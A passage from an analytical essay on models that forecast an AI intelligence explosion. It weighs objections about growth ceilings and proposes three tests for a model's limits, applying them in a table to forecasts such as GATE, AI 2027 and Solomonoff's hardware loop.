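Genewein and colleagues state the general objection to singular models, which is that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption. In finite natural systems, they argue, frictions typically slow growth long before the singularity, producing an S-shaped curve. They add that nobody knows when such frictions will begin to affect automated AI research.

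Ord replies to this objection in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* by arguing that a model can have a "finite domain of applicability" and still be successful within it. He expects a hyperbola to stop fitting at an earlier date than an exponential would, because it climbs faster, but not necessarily at a lower level of capability.

Ord's reply is sound if the ceiling slows progress only when growth is close to it, as in the logistic row of the table above. But it fails if ideas become steadily harder to find throughout the rise towards the ceiling, as in the finite-frontier rows, because even a ceiling a thousand times higher than the level of interest then delays the forecast substantially.

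Another objection is that a modeller who can choose the limit freely can get any answer. In Burtsev's equations, with $\beta = 2$ and a constant feedback strength of 4, acceleration ends 0.5 units before the limit. The loop therefore never amplifies if the modeller places the limit 0.4 units away, but it amplifies for 90 per cent of the distance if the limit is 5 units away. In the published calculation by Chan and colleagues, progress reaches ten times its starting pace if the limit is 88 doublings away but not if it is 44.

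Leaving the ceiling out of a model is also an assumption, equivalent to setting the ceiling at infinity, and it often rests on even less evidence than a finite ceiling does. The remedy for weak evidence is to show how much the forecast depends on the choice of ceiling.

### Three tests for a limit

A modeller who sets a limit needs evidence for it apart from the growth curve it is supposed to bend. World population totals were not enough to determine Kapitza's ceiling, whereas national figures pointed to the right limit by 1960, though not to when it would take effect. A modeller who sets no limit likewise needs some reason to think that nothing will interrupt growth before it reaches the forecast level. Solomonoff partly met this standard when he said that he could see enough new technologies for several more orders of magnitude of growth.

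If changing or removing a limit moves the forecast date of interest a lot, as removing the software cap does in GATE, the limit needs as much support as the growth rate. If the date barely moves, readers can ignore arguments about the limit.

Modellers can state the range over which they claim a model holds as a date, a level or a condition. Chan and colleagues use a condition, saying that progress accelerates as long as the returns to research stay above 1. Historical estimates for three areas of AI put those returns between 1.2 and 1.9, but researchers measured them at past levels of efficiency, so they are no evidence about returns many doublings from now.

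Stating a finite goal also avoids a mathematical problem. Li and colleagues show that if the feedback exponent might be barely above 1, the average wait for a singularity is infinite, even if one is certain to come. In their example, which uses a published range for the returns to research, the median wait among cases that end in a singularity is 17 months, but 15 per cent take more than five years and 7 per cent more than ten. The time to a thousandfold gain avoids the problem of an infinite average because it stays finite when the exponent falls to 1.

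The next table applies the tests to one model from each of the seven cases.

| Model | Limit | Independent evidence | Results with and without the limit | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 population forecast | None | None that growth would continue | No | None; the curve runs to infinity |
| Solomonoff's hardware loop | None | Some, for several orders of magnitude | No | Yes, about a hundredfold growth |
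| Jones and Tonetti's economy | Tasks that stay human | Weak, since ChatGPT supplied the history of automation | Yes, three different endings | Partial; the endings look alike for 75 years in one case |
| Davidson and Houlden's software explosion | Best possible software | Rough comparisons with the brain | A range of ceilings, but always one | Partial; results for gains within a year |
| Tadepalli's research loop | None | None that returns will last | No | None; the result concerns infinity |
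| GATE | World output, chips and software | Strong for output, fair for chips, weak for software | A range of caps | Partial; a warning about the economic forecasts |
| AI 2027's time-horizon forecast | None on the horizon | Disputed arguments about long tasks | Exponential growth as an alternative | Yes, up to the horizon a superhuman coder needs |

No model passes all three tests comfortably, and the models without a ceiling vary most on the third. Solomonoff and the AI 2027 team used singular equations to forecast finite goals, so a distant limit would not refute their forecasts, whereas any ceiling would eliminate Tadepalli's 49 per cent. Doing well on the tests does not make a forecast accurate. The AI 2027 team stated a clear range and still had to move its median by more than two years, mainly because of errors unrelated to a ceiling.

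The second test usually takes the least work, since it requires only another run of the same model. It is harder to apply to GATE, because some of GATE's simplifications keep the planner's problem solvable and its modellers cannot just delete them. They could still raise each numerical cap step by step until the forecast for a given year stopped changing. If it kept changing, that year's forecast would depend on the cap.
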